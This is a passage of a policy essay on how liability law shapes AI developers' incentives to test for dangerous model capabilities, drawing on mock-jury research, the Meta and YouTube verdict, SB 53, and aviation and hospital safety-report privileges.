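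The problem isn't new, but he gives two reasons why it could be worse in AI. First, AI developers have been much freer to stay ignorant of risks than makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, whose regulators can demand tests. Second, society relies on AI developers to discover the worst risks. If fear of lawsuits led a chemical company to skip a study, a university might do it instead, but few outsiders could do the same for an unreleased model.

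Making developers strictly liable would not solve this. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still matter, since it could bring punitive damages and lead jurors to award more for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might even make some incentives worse. For example, publishing a model's weights makes it harder for an attacker's victims to prove which model he used, which benefits the developer under either system. Negligence gives the developer a reason to hold back, because jurors might think publishing the weights was careless, but strict liability would remove that reason.

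His argument is about incentives, and the behaviour of the largest developers only partly fits it. Families were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by August 2025, and a year later the company still announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, so lawsuits evidently haven't stopped it from publishing warnings. But his argument concerns the tests a company decides not to run, and a published warning can't show which those are.

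### How jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

Developers have some reason to fear jurors. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident, varying whether the car maker had analysed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done. An economist would expect a sound analysis to help the company, because if it shows that a safety improvement would cost more than it was worth, then leaving it out wasn't negligent, let alone malicious.

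Even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and Viscusi reports in one summary of the work that such analyses made them more frequent. Companies that took safety more seriously on paper, by placing a higher value on human life as government agencies do, ended up paying more than those that used a lower value. Jurors seem to have treated the higher figure as a starting point for the award.

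Viscusi thinks real juries behave similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. In another case, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a van. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks this happens because jurors compare the 50 cents with one dead child, when they should compare the cost for every van with the small chance of an accident in each.

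The Chrysler case is a poor example of jurors punishing a sensible decision. Fitting the new latch to a million vans would have cost $600,000, which would have been worthwhile if it had saved a single life. Chrysler's better argument was that the old latch posed no significant risk. A judge also later cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the punitive damages against Chrysler in 2001.

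The experiment is also limited because its participants read a short description and answered individually, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. MacCoun's published response, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, treated the result as unsurprising after the public anger over the Ford Pinto. In a follow-up study, Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002), the size of the awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial, so a good lawyer might be able to reduce them. But the mock jurors also failed to follow instructions designed to make them weigh costs and benefits properly, so a developer shouldn't expect the judge's instructions to protect it.

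The results apply better to some AI documents than to others. Viscusi tested how jurors react when a company works out what a safety measure would cost and decides not to pay for it. An internal memo concluding that the last month of outside testing wasn't worth $5 million would closely resemble this, and jurors would probably compare the $5 million with the people who died. A system card that reports a dangerous ability and describes the safeguards against it puts no price on anyone's life. Jurors may well react to it more favourably, but the experiment didn't test that.

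Judges may be less likely than jurors to misjudge the risks described in such documents. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary citizens did. The citizens did especially badly with very large but very unlikely losses, and a catastrophe caused by AI fits that description fairly well.

### The trial of Meta and YouTube

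In 2026 a Los Angeles jury saw internal research and messages from the companies behind Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a young woman who had used both since childhood, claimed that their design had addicted her and harmed her mental health. Her lawyers relied heavily on these documents, including some in which Meta's staff worried about the effect on young users. Meta blamed other difficulties in her life. In March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

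The verdict is a warning to any company whose staff have put their worries in writing. But it doesn't prove that Meta would have done better without the research. Jurors also heard from the young woman, her experts and the companies' executives, and nobody can rerun the trial without the documents, whereas Viscusi could vary one fact at a time. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and judges can reduce or overturn such awards.

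In the example case, much of the material about Meta was never meant for the public, so the plaintiff could suggest that the company had known more than it admitted. A developer that had published the same concerns in a system card would be harder to accuse of this, though a plaintiff could more easily ask why it went ahead despite them.

### Why a developer might keep looking

The simplest reply to Ramakrishnan's objection is that ignorance is not a defence, since reasonable care can include looking for dangers. But this reply is only partly convincing, because plaintiffs can point to a test result that a company ignored, but would struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody had run it.

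SB 53 also now requires some disclosure, which makes it much harder for a large developer to say nothing. The act does less to prevent weak testing, because it leaves most of the choice of tests to the developer, which can choose weak ones and still summarise them honestly.

Good records can also protect a company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company is run can significantly reduce its exposure. That research shows what professionals in another industry expect, and isn't a study of verdicts. The argument is also limited to responsible developers. Records would help a developer that found a flaw and fixed it, but would hurt one that found the flaw and released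 the model anyway. A company deciding whether to run a test doesn't yet know which it will be.

The judges in *Dowling* thought it perverse to assume that fear of a lawsuit would inhibit a review meant to prevent lawsuits. That reasoning is persuasive for a leaking fitting on a ship, which costs little to mend once someone notices it. It is less persuasive for a dangerous ability in a model, which a developer may not know how to remove without losing much of what customers pay for. The court relied too on car makers' continued testing, but car makers also answer to a federal safety regulator.

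Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so. He also proposes making directors and senior managers personally liable for some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent evaluators. Personal liability could be more effective, because managers can still lose their own assets when the company has none left.

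Both proposals apply only if the victims first win their case. A developer that investigated so little that nobody could trace the harm to its model would never face the extra damages. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect such rules to be enough, so he calls for outside checks before anyone is hurt. Outsiders entitled to run a test could do so even if the developer was afraid to.

### What aviation and medicine protect

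Aviation has tried to encourage candour by limiting how some safety information can be used. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash in lawsuits for damages. Litigants can generally still use the factual reports of the Board's investigators, which leave out its conclusions about the cause. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator can't use those reports to punish them, with some exceptions, including accidents and crimes.

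Hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital analyses its mistakes and sends the analysis to a listed patient safety organisation, an injured patient usually can't obtain it. The act doesn't cover the patient's medical records, so the hospital can't hide what happened by sending them along with the analysis.

Both systems protect people's opinions about what went wrong and leave the underlying facts available. They also rely on someone other than the company to secure those facts. The Board can send investigators to a crash whether or not the airline wants them, and hospitals have to keep medical records.

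Legislators could copy this for AI by protecting a developer's candid analysis of an incident if the developer sent it to an independent body that shared the lessons with other developers. This would do little harm to injured people's cases, provided they could still get the logs, test results and emails. Protecting pre-release tests would harm their cases far more, because those tests are often the only proof that the developer knew of the danger. Aviation offers no precedent for protecting such tests, since an aircraft maker's own tests are not protected in this way. Under a law limited to incident analyses, the developer in the example case could keep its analysis of the attack private but would still have to produce the testers' plan and the message telling them to stop.
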